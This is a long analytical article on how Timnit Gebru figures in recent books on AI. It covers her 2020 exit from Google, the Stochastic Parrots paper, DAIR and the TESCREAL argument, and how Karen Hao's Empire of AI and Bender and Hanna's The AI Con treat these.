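# Timnit Gebru in Books on AI: Empire of AI, The AI Con and Other Accounts

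## Gebru's exit from Google and the ideas the books draw on

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who studies how artificial intelligence harms people, especially those with little say over it. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini, then a student at MIT, published *Gender Shades*, which tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs made almost no mistakes with white men but many with Black women. *Datasheets for Datasets*, on which Gebru was the lead author, proposed that engineers write down what their training data contains. She co-founded the network Black in AI, and from September 2018 she and Margaret Mitchell ran Google's Ethical AI team.

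Gebru and Google give different accounts of how she left the company in December 2020. The main recent books to discuss her departure and the ideas around it are Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's *The AI Con*, both published in 2025. Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* came out in 2024, and Gebru's own book, *Deep Unlearning*, is due in February 2027. Because some of these writers are close to her, this section starts with the dates and documents.

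### The exit, October to December 2020

The dispute concerned a survey article. In September 2020 Gebru asked Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models, systems such as those behind ChatGPT that are trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Bender had not, and they decided to write a paper together, with a graduate student of Bender's, Mitchell and three more of Gebru's colleagues. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, gives the fullest account of what followed, much of it from Gebru's memory and notes. Gebru told Jeff Dean, the head of research at Google, about the draft that October, and Dean replied that he would learn from reading it. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (the Stochastic Parrots paper) entered Google's internal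 review on 7 October. Google approved it a day later, Vice reported, and the authors sent it to an academic conference.

On Thursday 19 November, six weeks after the paper was approved, Megan Kacholia, a vice-president of engineering, called Gebru into a video meeting at short notice. She told Gebru to retract the paper or remove her name and those of her Google colleagues by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia said that product leaders and others in the company had found the work unacceptable, but was vague about why. On Thanksgiving Day, Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, read her a document listing criticisms of the paper, which he had been instructed not to hand over. According to Gebru's notes, it contained no specific edits. Its unnamed writers complained that the paper treated its topics too casually and too bleakly, and claimed that Google had engineered its own language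 models to avoid the problems in question.

She spent the holiday writing a six-page reply, in which she asked how she might revise the paper, and sent the reply the next day. On Monday 30 November, Kacholia answered by asking her to confirm that she had either withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

Gebru then wrote two emails, both on Tuesday 1 December. In one she told Kacholia that she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for later research. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to see her team through the change. She sent the other email to an internal mailing list for women at Google Brain, the company's main AI laboratory. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* includes its full text. In it she told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity,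 saying that no leader was held accountable for the results. She also described the order to retract, and accused the company of silencing marginalised people.

Kacholia replied on Wednesday 2 December that Google would not meet the conditions and that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects". She added that parts of the mailing-list message were inconsistent with what Google expects of a manager. Gebru was travelling in Texas and first heard the news from one of her staff, who asked whether she had resigned.

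In a Twitter post that NDTV quoted, Gebru announced that Dean had fired her for the email to the list. Dean wrote to his staff on the Thursday morning, in a memo that Platformer also printed. He said that the paper did not meet Google's bar for publication, that Gebru had set conditions for staying, and that the company had accepted her decision to resign. Google kept to this account, saying it had "accepted and expedited" her resignation, Dave and Dastin reported for Reuters later that month.

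The two sides disagree less about what happened than about whether to call it a firing or a resignation. Gebru wrote that she would leave if Google refused her terms; Dean's memo and Simonite's description of her email agree on this. She did not offer to leave that day, which Kacholia in effect conceded by describing a departure faster than Gebru's email reflected. Google therefore chose the date, and it cited as a further reason a second email in which she did not offer to resign. "Fired" seems the better description, though it leaves out that she had raised the possibility of leaving. Vice went further and argued that California law counts a worker as fired if she gives a leaving date and the employer ends the job at once. Gebru had offered to agree on a date but had not named one, so the rule may not fit her case exactly.

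Dean also wrote that Google requires two weeks for internal review and that the authors had shared the paper only a day before its deadline. Gebru's supporters inside the company responded with data from Google's own review system, reported by Vice, showing that most approvals came just before a deadline and 41 per cent came after it. The rule may well have existed, but Google did not routinely enforce it.

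Simonite could not establish who inside Google wanted the paper stopped, or why. Some employees pointed to the money at stake in search and advertising, others to rivalry with teams closer to the products. Since her first months at Google, Gebru had also clashed with management over its treatment of women. She told MIT Technology Review on 14 December that she did not think her exit was just about the paper. By then thousands of people, including more than 2,600 Google employees, had signed a petition against her dismissal. In February 2021 Google also fired Mitchell, accusing her of taking confidential documents out of the company.

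### The Stochastic Parrots paper and Google's objections

The conference accepted the paper nine days after Gebru's exit, according to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*. It came out in March 2021 under four names, one of them the thinly disguised "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Bender's (2021) lecture slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, credit all seven contributors. They ran no new experiments and aimed to take stock of what other researchers had already found. Karen Hao, who summarised the draft in December 2020 in MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*, noted its 128 references.

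Most of the argument is about size. BERT, the language model that Google had built into its search engine, learned from 3.3 billion words, and OpenAI's GPT-3 from almost half a trillion. Collections that large come from the open web, and nobody can read through them to check what they contain. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, call this problem "documentation debt" and argue that it makes bias hard to trace. The collections include racist and sexist text. They are also slanted in a subtler way, because people in rich countries write far more of the web than people with poor internet access. Movements such as Black Lives Matter try to change how people speak, and a model trained on large amounts of older text will tend to reproduce the usage they object to.

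Larger models also cost more and use more electricity. The authors argue that only wealthy organisations can afford to train the largest models, while climate change does the most damage to communities that benefit little from them.

The title refers to a further danger. Bender and colleagues compared language models, which mimic text statistically, to a parrot that can repeat an insult without knowing what it means. Because the output is fluent, readers assume it was written by someone who understands it. Their example is from 2017, when Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew, and the police arrested him. They added that money and talent were going into ever larger models instead of systems that might understand language, or that might do well with small, carefully chosen data. They recommended that developers weigh the environmental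 and financial costs first, document their data, and look for research directions other than building larger models.

Dean objected that the paper ignored too much relevant research. He said it discussed the energy use of large models without covering later work on efficiency, and bias without covering recent work on reducing it. According to MIT Technology Review, the draft did cite several efforts of both kinds, and its authors argued that these had not gone far enough. Even if Dean was right about the gaps, authors can usually fix missing citations by adding them, and Bender said she was open to suggestions. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said the company had always checked his own submissions for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review.

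Dean returned to the energy figures so often that colleagues joked about it. The draft relied on estimates that Emma Strubell and colleagues had published in 2019. MIT Technology Review reported that, by these estimates, developing one language model by neural architecture search, in which a program tries many designs and keeps the best, would have produced 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide, about as much as five American cars over their lifetimes. Training a version of BERT once would have produced 1,438 pounds, roughly as much as a return flight between New York and San Francisco.

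In April 2021 David Patterson, Dean and others at Google and Berkeley replied with *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. Using Google's own records, they put the architecture search at 3.2 tons, about 88 times less than Strubell's group had estimated. Strubell's group had assumed that every trial used a full-sized model on ordinary hardware in an average data centre, whereas Google's engineers had searched with a small stand-in model on more efficient machines. This is a serious correction to the most striking number in the debate, but it does not remove the worry about emissions, because Patterson's group also estimated that training GPT-3 had produced 552 tons. The paper appeared four months after Gebru's exit, so nobody could have expected her to cite it in November 2020.

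### DAIR

In the interview of 14 December, Gebru called for much more independent research, so that people in her field had an alternative to military funding or a corporate salary. By the following June, Simonite reported, she was raising money for an institute modelled on her Google team and on Black in AI. She launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) on 2 December 2021, a year to the day after Kacholia's email.

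DAIR is a non-profit funded mainly by foundation grants. "Distributed" means that its researchers stay in their own countries and communities instead of moving to a technology hub, reflecting the view that people who live with the effects of AI should help decide what to study. One of its subjects is the low-paid workers who label and filter data for AI companies. The arrangement frees its staff from the kind of order Gebru received in 2020. However, Simonite observed of the field in general that philanthropy cannot match corporate budgets, and that few outside institutions can assemble the data and computing power that companies have.

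### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru's most contested work since then concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, she and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that seven overlapping ideologies drive the pursuit of AGI. They call these ideologies TESCREAL, an acronym that DAIR's *TESCREAL* dates to 2023. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence*, a public conversation with Gebru, Torres explained the letters roughly as follows.

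| Ideology | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Use technology to enhance human beings radically |
| Extropianism | The first organised transhumanist movement, from the early 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | Expect an AI that improves itself until it far surpasses people |
| Cosmism (modern) | Settle space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | Train oneself to reason as well as possible |
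| Effective altruism | Do the most good possible |
| Longtermism | Treat improving the far future as a key moral priority of our time |

Torres, a former longtermist, explained the last step with arithmetic. By one estimate, the reachable universe could hold 10^58 future people. About 1.3 billion people now live in poverty, a tiny number by comparison, so someone who wants to help as many people as possible will focus on the distant future. By this reasoning, AGI matters more than almost anything, because it could secure that future or destroy it.

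Gebru and Torres link the TESCREAL ideologies to eugenics through transhumanism, in steps that Jaiswal (2025) sets out in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Eugenicists from Francis Galton onward wanted to improve the human stock by influencing who had children, and some of them developed the idea of going beyond humanity. Globaia, in a guide to the paper, dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957 and names the biologist Julian Huxley as the link to the British Eugenics Society. Genetic engineering later promised changes within a single generation, and Gebru and Torres call the movement around this promise a second wave of eugenics. They connect the other ideologies to this movement through shared members, meetings and donors. Ben Goertzel, for instance, who helped to popularise the term AGI, also wrote a Cosmist manifesto. They also argue that eugenicist attitudes survive in these circles, citing the preoccupation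 with IQ and the approving references to Charles Murray, a writer on race and intelligence.

Another part of the paper draws directly on Gebru's training as an electrical engineer. At Apple she had worked with components whose data sheets stated what each part could do, and *Datasheets for Datasets* brought that practice to AI. She and Torres extend it to whole systems. They argue that an engineer can test a product against its purpose, but a system meant to do anything has no stated purpose, so nobody can design tests that show where it is safe to use. They want researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. One could reply that developers can test a general system one use at a time, though the list of uses would never be complete. The argument doesn't depend on the history of eugenics, so a reader can accept it while rejecting everything else the paper says about TESCREAL.

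Critics have mainly objected to grouping the ideologies together. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share unspoken assumptions, such as that AI will shape the future more than almost any other technology, and that the acronym helps outsiders notice them. But people who share assumptions can want opposite things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the rationalist community, wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will lead to deaths, yet both count as TESCREAL. Brennan adds that plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and that many people who build AI have never heard of these ideologies. Brennan mostly criticises Torres, who has written more on the subject, but Gebru co-wrote the *First Monday* paper. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024),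 a study of how people talk about AGI, makes a milder version of the same criticism, that sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is.

Gebru's defence is that these people attend the same conferences and belong to one another's movements. She and Torres acknowledge that not everyone who works on AGI holds the views they describe. These points are reasonable, but shared conferences are only evidence of a social circle, and the paper's argument depends on a shared motive.

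A simpler objection to the argument about descent from eugenics is that an idea's ancestry does not tell us whether it is true or harmful. At the Truthdig event, when Torres granted that effective altruism can sound appealing, Gebru answered that twentieth-century eugenicists also wanted to do the most good possible. People who campaigned for clean water wanted that too, so the aim does not show that a movement is harmful. The evidence about present attitudes to race and IQ is more relevant because it concerns what people in these movements believe now, but it has to be established for each person, and grouping seven ideologies under the label TESCREAL makes that harder.

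## Karen Hao's Empire of AI

Karen Hao studied mechanical engineering at MIT before becoming a journalist, and she has covered AI for MIT Technology Review, the Wall Street Journal and the Atlantic. Her first book, *Empire of AI*, came out in May 2025. It is a history of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Decolonizing the Future*, an interview with Hao (Hendrix, 2025), reports that she conducted 300 interviews for the book with around 260 people, about 90 of them current or former OpenAI employees. The company declined to cooperate. Hao told Hendrix that she had first wanted to write about the AI industry as a new form of empire, and built the book around OpenAI to give readers a concrete story.

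In *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*, from the book's prologue, Hao compares AI companies to European empires. The empires seized resources, exploited the labour of the people they conquered, and justified this by claiming to bring progress and by pointing to rival empires. Hao argues that AI companies take the work of writers and artists, the data of people who post online, and land, energy and water for their data centres. They pay workers in countries such as Kenya very little to clean up the data, and they too talk about progress and about competitors they have to beat. She accepts that the companies do not use comparable violence.

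In a later interview with Bianet, a Turkish news site, Hao added control over knowledge to the list. She said the companies have hired most of the top AI researchers, so most AI research is filtered to suit the companies before it reaches the public. Hao cited Gebru's exit from Google as an example of what can happen to a researcher whose work does not suit them.

### Where Gebru appears

Gebru appears in at least two chapters and the epilogue of Hao's book, according to Doria's unofficial chapter-by-chapter summary, also titled *Empire of AI*. Doria paraphrases and comments freely, so the summary is a better guide to what Hao covers than to her wording.

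Hao introduces Gebru in chapter 2, which covers the founding of OpenAI in 2015. Gebru saw a group of mostly white men receive enormous sums to protect humanity from hypothetical future harms while AI systems were already reinforcing discrimination in policing, lending and housing. Her reaction led to the network that became Black in AI. The book thus shows Gebru as a critic of OpenAI five years before she left Google, which the news coverage of her exit gave readers little reason to expect.

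Chapter 7, "Science in Captivity", covers Gebru's exit from Google. Hao starts in 2020, when OpenAI let outside developers use GPT-3 and researchers at other companies began to suspect that language models would become the centre of the field. She covers Emma Strubell's estimates of carbon emissions and Gebru's earlier career. GPT-3 was producing racist and misogynist text during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, and Gebru thought the enthusiasm for it inside Google was detached from reality. Hao then describes the writing of the Stochastic Parrots paper, the order to retract it and the Thanksgiving deadline. She also covers the protests after Gebru's exit, an apology from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Jeff Dean's long dispute with Strubell.

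Most of the scenes at Google were public by the end of 2020. Less than two weeks after her exit, Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she had cried when Megan Kacholia ordered her to retract the paper. She had hoped that if she stopped arguing about diversity, she could at least get her work done. She said the authors had sent the draft to many of the researchers they cited, including some who built language models and some who were likely to disagree, and had gathered the replies in a document to work through. This weakens Dean's complaint that they had ignored relevant research, because they evidently still meant to correct the draft.

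Hao adds background on OpenAI that suggests a possible motive for Google. Google had invented the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, but after GPT-3 it seemed to have fallen behind OpenAI in using it. A paper that questioned the whole approach came at a bad time. This explanation is plausible, and it addresses a question Simonite had to leave open in 2021. However, Doria also reports that many executives regarded GPT-3 in 2020 as intriguing but provisional, and that Google was more cautious than OpenAI about releasing such a model. If Google's leaders were not yet in a hurry, fear of OpenAI explains less about November 2020 than about the period after ChatGPT.

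Hao also reports more about the aftermath, though some of it was already known. When Dean and his colleagues published their reply on carbon emissions, Fortune (2021) noted that Gebru's supporters blamed him for her exit. In Doria's account, Hao presents the dispute as a way of reducing a broad criticism to technical details that only the company has the data to settle. This criticism is partly right, because Strubell's group had to estimate, and Google then faulted the estimate using records that outsiders could not consult. But Google's correction to the most striking example was too large to count as a technicality.

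Hao seems to have kept the phrase from the headline of her 2020 article, that Google forced Gebru out. Doria uses it too, and describes Google's talk of accepting a resignation as a pretence. "Forced out" is accurate whether one calls the event a firing or a resignation under pressure, but it leaves out that Gebru had offered to leave if Google refused her conditions. Doria mentions neither that offer nor Gebru's email to the women's mailing list, though the summary may have left out material that is in Hao's chapter.

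### Hao's part in the events

Hao also played a small part in the events. Bender gave her the draft of the Stochastic Parrots paper, and Hao's article about it appeared on 4 December 2020, two days after Kacholia's email. Bender asked MIT Technology Review not to publish the draft itself, because the authors did not want such an early version circulating, and she withheld the names of the Google co-authors, who might have faced reprisals. Neither Gebru nor Google would comment beyond what they had already posted. The article therefore relied on Dean's memo for his side of the argument, while Bender could respond to it in an interview.

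The article let people outside Google judge what the company had objected to. More than 1,400 Google employees had signed the letter of protest when the article came out, and many more signed over the next eleven days, although by then many other outlets were covering the story. In the book, Hao is open about her involvement. Doria lists her among the reporters who turned the conflict into a public test of whether companies could tolerate dissent from their own researchers.

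This does not make Hao's account unreliable, since the emails survive and establish most of what happened. But her book and her 2020 article are not independent of each other, and on matters the emails leave open, such as Google's motives, she started from the view of Bender, who co-wrote the paper. Hao has since endorsed Bender's book, *The AI Con*.

### What the case shows about control of research

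When Bianet asked how companies silence critical research, citing Gebru as the example, Hao described several methods. Legal and communications departments review papers before publication. Managers decide which questions get money and computing power, so some studies never begin. Employees who go public with their concerns can lose their jobs, and she said companies have become more forceful about this since Google's treatment of Gebru.

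Gebru's case is good evidence that a company can stop a paper for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Google approved the draft, then ordered her to withdraw it without naming the reviewers or asking for specific changes. It is much harder to say how common such orders are. Nicolas Le Roux's remark that Google had never checked the quality of his literature reviews supports Hao's account because it suggests that managers singled this paper out, but it therefore also counts against the idea that they routinely treated research this way.

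Gebru's own account supports the routine version. She told MIT Technology Review that Google had watered down her team's results before, when public relations and policy staff objected to particular wording, and that she had expected the same to happen to this paper. She also described senior people in Google's cloud business as supportive of her team. She describes a company where some executives wanted her advice and others wanted her to stop, which is less orderly than an empire controlling what people know.

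Gebru noted that people were comparing technology companies to tobacco companies, which had suppressed research although they knew about the problems. The comparison only partly fits this case, because the Stochastic Parrots paper reviewed work that other scientists had already published, and Google could not have kept those findings secret. It could only try to keep its own employees from putting their names to them, and it partly succeeded. The paper still came out, thanks in part to Bender, who had tenure at a university and had nothing to fear from Google.

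Bender worried in 2020 about the studies that nobody would attempt after seeing what had happened to Gebru. That effect could be much larger than the loss of one paper, but it leaves almost no trace, and its size can't be estimated from a single dismissal.

Hao's general claim therefore depends on her other evidence. Doria describes professors who take second jobs at companies, university laboratories that can no longer afford the computing power, and firms that, after ChatGPT, stopped disclosing what data they train on. OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Together these make a reasonable case that a few companies have great influence over what the public learns about AI. But most of this evidence is about money and secrecy, and very little is about the suppression of finished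 papers. Hao writes in the prologue that the number of researchers with no ties to the industry has "rapidly dwindled", but she gives no figure there.

Gebru rejected the contrast between honest universities and corrupt companies because, in her view, both have the same racist and sexist habits and the same people move between them. She wanted more independent research and legal protection for employees who do ethics research at companies, and she did not think companies should stop doing that research.

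### Belief in AGI

Hao began her research assuming that predictions of an AI utopia or apocalypse were marketing. She told Bianet that she changed her mind after meeting people who sincerely believe that AI might kill everyone and have devoted their lives to preventing it. Executives then use these sincere hopes and fears to ward off regulation. She told Hendrix that the companies resemble the British, Dutch and French empires, which claimed to be better than their rivals and to offer the people they ruled a chance of heaven. Each AI company, she said, likewise presents itself as the only one able to lead people to heaven and save them from hell. She calls people who want to build AGI quickly "Boomers" and those who fear it "Doomers".

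In the prologue, by contrast, Hao describes AGI as "largely rhetorical", an excuse for OpenAI to pursue more wealth and power. The two statements are consistent if the first is about researchers and the second about the company's leadership. She doesn't make clear how much Altman himself believes, and perhaps nobody outside his circle could find out.

Gebru and Torres also take the belief in AGI seriously, but they trace its origins through transhumanism to eugenics. Hao is more interested in its uses. According to Doria, Hao argues near the end of the book that a grand mission attracts talented staff, brings in money and political support, and is vague enough for OpenAI to redefine whenever its plans change. Hao touches on eugenics in chapter 4, noting that people who tried to measure intelligence often did so to justify racism and class hierarchy. This resembles part of Gebru's argument,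 but Hao applies it to the concept of intelligence and does not trace today's AI companies to a eugenicist movement.

Hao's version is easier to defend than the TESCREAL argument, whose critics object that people in the seven groups want very different things. Hao can accept this objection, because a mission can help OpenAI recruit and raise money even if its employees disagree about what AGI will do. But her account explains less, since it doesn't cover why this particular mission took hold.

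The word TESCREAL is not in the published prologue, Hao's interviews with Bianet and Hendrix, or Doria's summaries of the chapters where Gebru appears. Hao may use it in passing elsewhere in the nearly 500-page book, but she does not rely on it to explain her argument.

### DAIR and Te Hiku Media

Hao returns to Gebru in the epilogue, "How the Empire Falls", where she describes alternatives to the large companies. Her main example is Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand organisation that builds tools for the Māori language. Peter-Lucas Jones and Keoni Mahelona, who lead the project, wanted to transcribe archive recordings of Māori speakers, including elders whose speech showed less English influence.

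They worked in an unusual order. As Hao explained to Bianet, they first asked the community whether it wanted such a model at all. They then taught people what AI was and why the project needed data, obtained informed consent, and invited them to record samples of speech. Finally, they asked which learning tools to build. Anyone who wants to use the data must accept a licence that restricts how they use it.

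The example also illustrates a complaint from the Stochastic Parrots paper that language models favour people who already dominate the web. Hoolboom (2025), in *AI (August 2025)*, reading notes on the book, records Hao's figures that about 7,000 languages survive, half of them endangered, and that Google Translate supported 2 per cent of the 7,000 and GPT-4 only 0.2 per cent.

Hao presents DAIR as another alternative, alongside the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which the sociologist Milagros Miceli pays data labelers to research their own industry. DAIR addresses the problem of captive research that Hao raised in chapter 7. Te Hiku's system is close to what Gebru and Torres recommend in their paper on TESCREAL, where they favor systems that have a defined purpose and that their makers can test.

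Hao rejects the idea that AI can benefit people broadly only if they surrender their privacy, their work and their say in how companies develop it. One useful model built with consent is enough to refute that idea. But these examples don't show that small projects could replace general systems, because transcribing one language is a narrow task, and Hao offers little evidence about the many other things people now use AI for.

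### The water error

The book's best-known mistake concerns a data centre that Google planned in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile. Google had estimated that the centre would use 169 litres of drinking water a second. In chapter 12, Hao wrote that this could be more than a thousand times what the district's 88,000 residents consumed, and she repeated the comparison to Hendrix when the book came out. Silicon Reckoner's *Empire of AI, an appreciation* reproduces the passage.

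In November 2025, after the blogger Andy Masley and others had checked the numbers, Hao acknowledged that a mistake with units had made the comparison 1,000 times too high. Her figure for the residents was 5,097,946 litres in 2019, which she traced to the local water agency's reply to a freedom of information request. For 88,000 people, that is about 0.16 litres each per day, less than a glass of water. If the unit is cubic metres (1,000 litres each), each person used about 159 litres a day, an ordinary amount. The data centre would then have used roughly as much water as the whole district, which is still a lot during a drought.

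Hao's mistake about water use does not affect what she says about Gebru. Masley, in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, notes that all her points about water are in one chapter, "Plundered Earth", and nothing in her account of Gebru's exit depends on them. But the mistake has some bearing on the dispute over Strubell's figures. It went uncorrected through publication and six months of interviews, until outsiders checked the arithmetic. That is a reason to give Dean's corrections more weight than Hao apparently does, whatever his motives.

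### Reviews

The book won the National Book Critics Circle Award for non-fiction, and reviewers have mostly praised its reporting outside Silicon Valley. Tim Wu made this point in the New York Times, as Hendrix mentions. Daily Maverick's *The new imperialism* (2025) focuses on cheap labour and resource consumption, while Washington Socialist's *The New Colonialism* focuses on the parallel with colonial empires. Silicon Reckoner quotes a review in SIAM News by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who called the empire metaphor "very apt".

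Gebru gets little attention in this discussion. Silicon Reckoner's long, admiring essay never names her, though it quotes at length from the chapters on data workers and data centres, which its author found so disturbing that he had to keep putting the book down. Hoolboom's notes copy out the phrase "science in captivity", observe that corporate money was eroding independent research, and end with a quotation from Bender, but they leave out Gebru, whose story fills the chapter the phrase comes from. *‘Empire of AI’ reflects on cutting edge of innovation* (2025) quotes Hao's sentence about the dwindling number of independent researchers, part of the argument that Gebru's case supports. Hendrix did not ask about Gebru, but Bianet's interviewer did, and thought that Hao had placed special emphasis on the firing.

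These reviews are too few to show that reviewers in general pass over her. If they do, the most likely reason is that her exit had been famous for more than four years, while few readers had heard of the workers in Kenya and Venezuela or the activists in Chile.

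## Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's The AI Con

*The AI Con*, by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, came out in May 2025, the same month as Hao's book. Bender wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper with Gebru. Hanna, a sociologist, was a senior research scientist on Google's Ethical AI team, which Gebru and Mitchell ran, and is now director of research at DAIR.

Bender and Hanna argue in *The AI Con* that "AI" is a marketing term for several kinds of automation that have little in common. Companies sell these products with inflated claims about what the technology will do for people or to them, which Bender and Hanna call AI hype. In their view, the hype draws attention away from a few companies that are getting rich on other people's writing, data and labour.

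### The authors' ties to Gebru

The book grew out of a podcast that began in a group chat between Bender, Hanna, Gebru and Mitchell. In April 2022 they were discussing how to answer hype that was too long to rebut in a few posts. Mitchell suggested copying *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television show whose characters mock bad science-fiction films as they watch them. A few months later Bender found an hour-long blog post by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. She and Hanna critiqued it in a three-session livestream, then continued with other targets as *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*.

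Gebru and Hao both endorse the book on its cover. In a longer version of her endorsement, on the website of *The AI Con*, Gebru praises Bender and Hanna's "independence from the tech companies" and says they are among the few writers on AI who put the public's interests before personal gain. Neither works for a technology company, so the praise is fair on that point. But Hanna works for Gebru, and DAIR promotes the book on its own website. The endorsement shows that Gebru agrees with the book, which readers would already have expected.

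Hao's endorsement is less predictable, though she too was on good terms with Bender and Hanna. In *The AI Con*, a May 2025 episode of the podcast The Vocal Fries, Bender called Hao's reporting "amazing" and looked forward to Hao's book, which she had not yet read. Agreement between the two books about Google or OpenAI is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if their authors were strangers.

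Their closeness to Gebru gives Bender and Hanna direct access to her thinking. She stood in for Bender on an episode of the podcast in April 2024, about five months before they finished the manuscript, and explained the TESCREAL argument to Hanna at length. But the closeness also meant that nobody involved had much reason to test that argument. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review, complains that Bender and Hanna rarely respond to objections, and the complaint seems justified for the material from Gebru.

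### What the book takes from her work

The book's most visible borrowing from the 2021 paper is the phrase "stochastic parrots". Bender and Hanna ask readers to imagine scare quotes around "AI" or replace it with a ridiculous phrase, and this is one of their suggestions for large language models. The paper used the parrot comparison to make an argument about fluent text that nobody meant. The book's opening chapter includes it in a list of jokes, next to "mathy maths" and "a racist pile of linear algebra". Bender and Hanna make the argument later, when they explain that readers make sense of a chatbot's output by imagining a mind behind it.

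Bender and Hanna also reuse the paper's example of the Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested over a mistranslated "good morning". They add that he was posing next to a bulldozer and that the authorities never asked an Arabic speaker to check the translation. They use the case to illustrate a pattern in which someone oversells a system, other people trust it, and somebody gets hurt.

Bender and Hanna return to Gebru's criticism of undocumented data with a more disturbing example. Apps that "undress" a person in a photograph let teenagers make fake pornography of their classmates. Bender and Hanna say such apps are possible because developers trained image generators on collections "so enormous no one could possibly verify each individual image". The collections contain a lot of pornography and some child sexual abuse material. The Stochastic Parrots paper was about text, where unexamined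 data often does harm by introducing a slant that is hard to see. The harm is obvious with images, which makes the case for checking the data first stronger.

A passage quoted in the hostile review credits Gebru and Joy Buolamwini with showing that AI systems "cannot 'see' darker skin". This description is loose, since *Gender Shades* measured how often programs misidentified a person's gender. The book is more exact in its cases of facial recognition. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his daughters because a search of 49 million photographs had matched his driving licence to a video of a theft. The detectives admitted the mistake only when he held the printed frame beside his face.

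Even the exceptions Bender and Hanna allow resemble Gebru's. They accept spell-checkers and software that helps radiologists decide which parts of a scan to examine, because these tools are "well scoped, well tested" and trained on suitable data. Gebru and Torres recommend almost the same thing in the TESCREAL paper.

### How the authors tell of her exit

In the preface, Bender and Hanna call Gebru and Mitchell "our colleagues" without mentioning that Google dismissed them. The first chapter introduces Hanna as a former member of the Ethical AI team. None of the reviewers discussed below mentions Gebru's exit, which suggests that it takes up little of the book. The reviews mention DAIR only as Hanna's employer.

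Bender and Hanna have told the story elsewhere, and their versions differ. Bender told The Vocal Fries that Google fired Gebru, and then Mitchell, for raising the current harms of AI. The notes that DAIR published with the April 2024 episode say that Google fired Gebru "for raising issues of discrimination in the workplace". Bender's version fits only the dispute over the paper, while the notes fit only the email to the women's mailing list.

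Bender uses Gebru's firing mainly to criticize Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google to warn that AI might wipe out humanity. Jake Tapper of CNN asked him where he had been when Google fired Gebru and Mitchell, and by Bender's account he answered that his concerns were "more existential than theirs". Bender took this to mean that a danger counted only if it could reach someone as privileged as Hinton. He could also have meant that everyone's death would be worse than discrimination, which is hard to dispute if one thinks extinction is possible.

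### TESCREAL in chapter 6

Chapter 6 covers the ideas behind AGI. On the podcast, Gebru explained that the acronym TESCREAL began as a practical solution. She and Torres had wanted to write about the links between AGI and eugenics, but they kept having to explain which movement each person belonged to. Torres suggested defining the movements as a group first and offered her a veto over the strange name.

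According to Kevin Crane, who reviewed the book for the socialist website Counterfire, Bender and Hanna briefly explain the seven terms and say that the definitions matter less than how the ideas fit together. In Crane's summary, transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism are extraordinary claims without evidence, and rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism are outrageous conclusions that people draw from those claims.

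This differs substantially from the original paper, which connected the movements largely through shared members, meetings and donors. An argument with premises and conclusions is easier to examine than a social circle, but this one does not fit all seven movements. The hostile reviewer states the case for longtermism in three steps: there will be many people in the future, they matter, and we can affect their lives. Someone can accept all three without believing in superhuman machines or the settlement of space. The figure of 10^58 future people does depend on those beliefs, and so does the conclusion that almost nothing in the present matters by comparison. Bender and Hanna have a good argument against that version of longtermism.

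Bender and Hanna seem to go further than Gebru on eugenics. She called transhumanists the direct descendants of the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. The hostile reviewer quotes Bender and Hanna as saying that longtermism itself has its "origins in the Anglo-American eugenics movement", and he reports that their only evidence is that Julian Huxley, who coined "transhumanism", was a eugenicist. That skips most of the steps that made Gebru and Torres's history worth considering.

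Hanna gave a more recent example on The Vocal Fries. An early version of "Sparks of AGI", a paper by Sébastien Bubeck and others, took its definition of intelligence from a newspaper statement by Linda Gottfredson that, according to Hanna, goes on to make racist claims. This shows that AI researchers can pick up such material without much care, but not that they share its views. The statement's absence from later versions is some evidence that they don't.

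Bender told The Vocal Fries that the TESCREAL paper is "essential reading" and that she gives it to students who are excited about AI. Sources are easier to miss in the book. She told Hendrix (2025), in *Taking on the AI Con*, that the editor had not let her and Hanna put note numbers in the text, so readers have to look in the endnotes. That may be why Crane attributes the acronym to unnamed "critics". He also expands the E as "effective accelerationism", a rival movement that wants AI built faster.

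### Boosters and doomers

Bender and Hanna call people who promise great benefits from AI "boosters" and people who warn that it may destroy humanity "doomers". According to a chapter-by-chapter summary by Co-liberative Computing, they argue that both groups assume AI will inevitably become extremely powerful. In their view, both the hope and the fear make the companies that build AI look more important, and politicians then worry about imaginary machines and neglect the people whom existing systems already harm.

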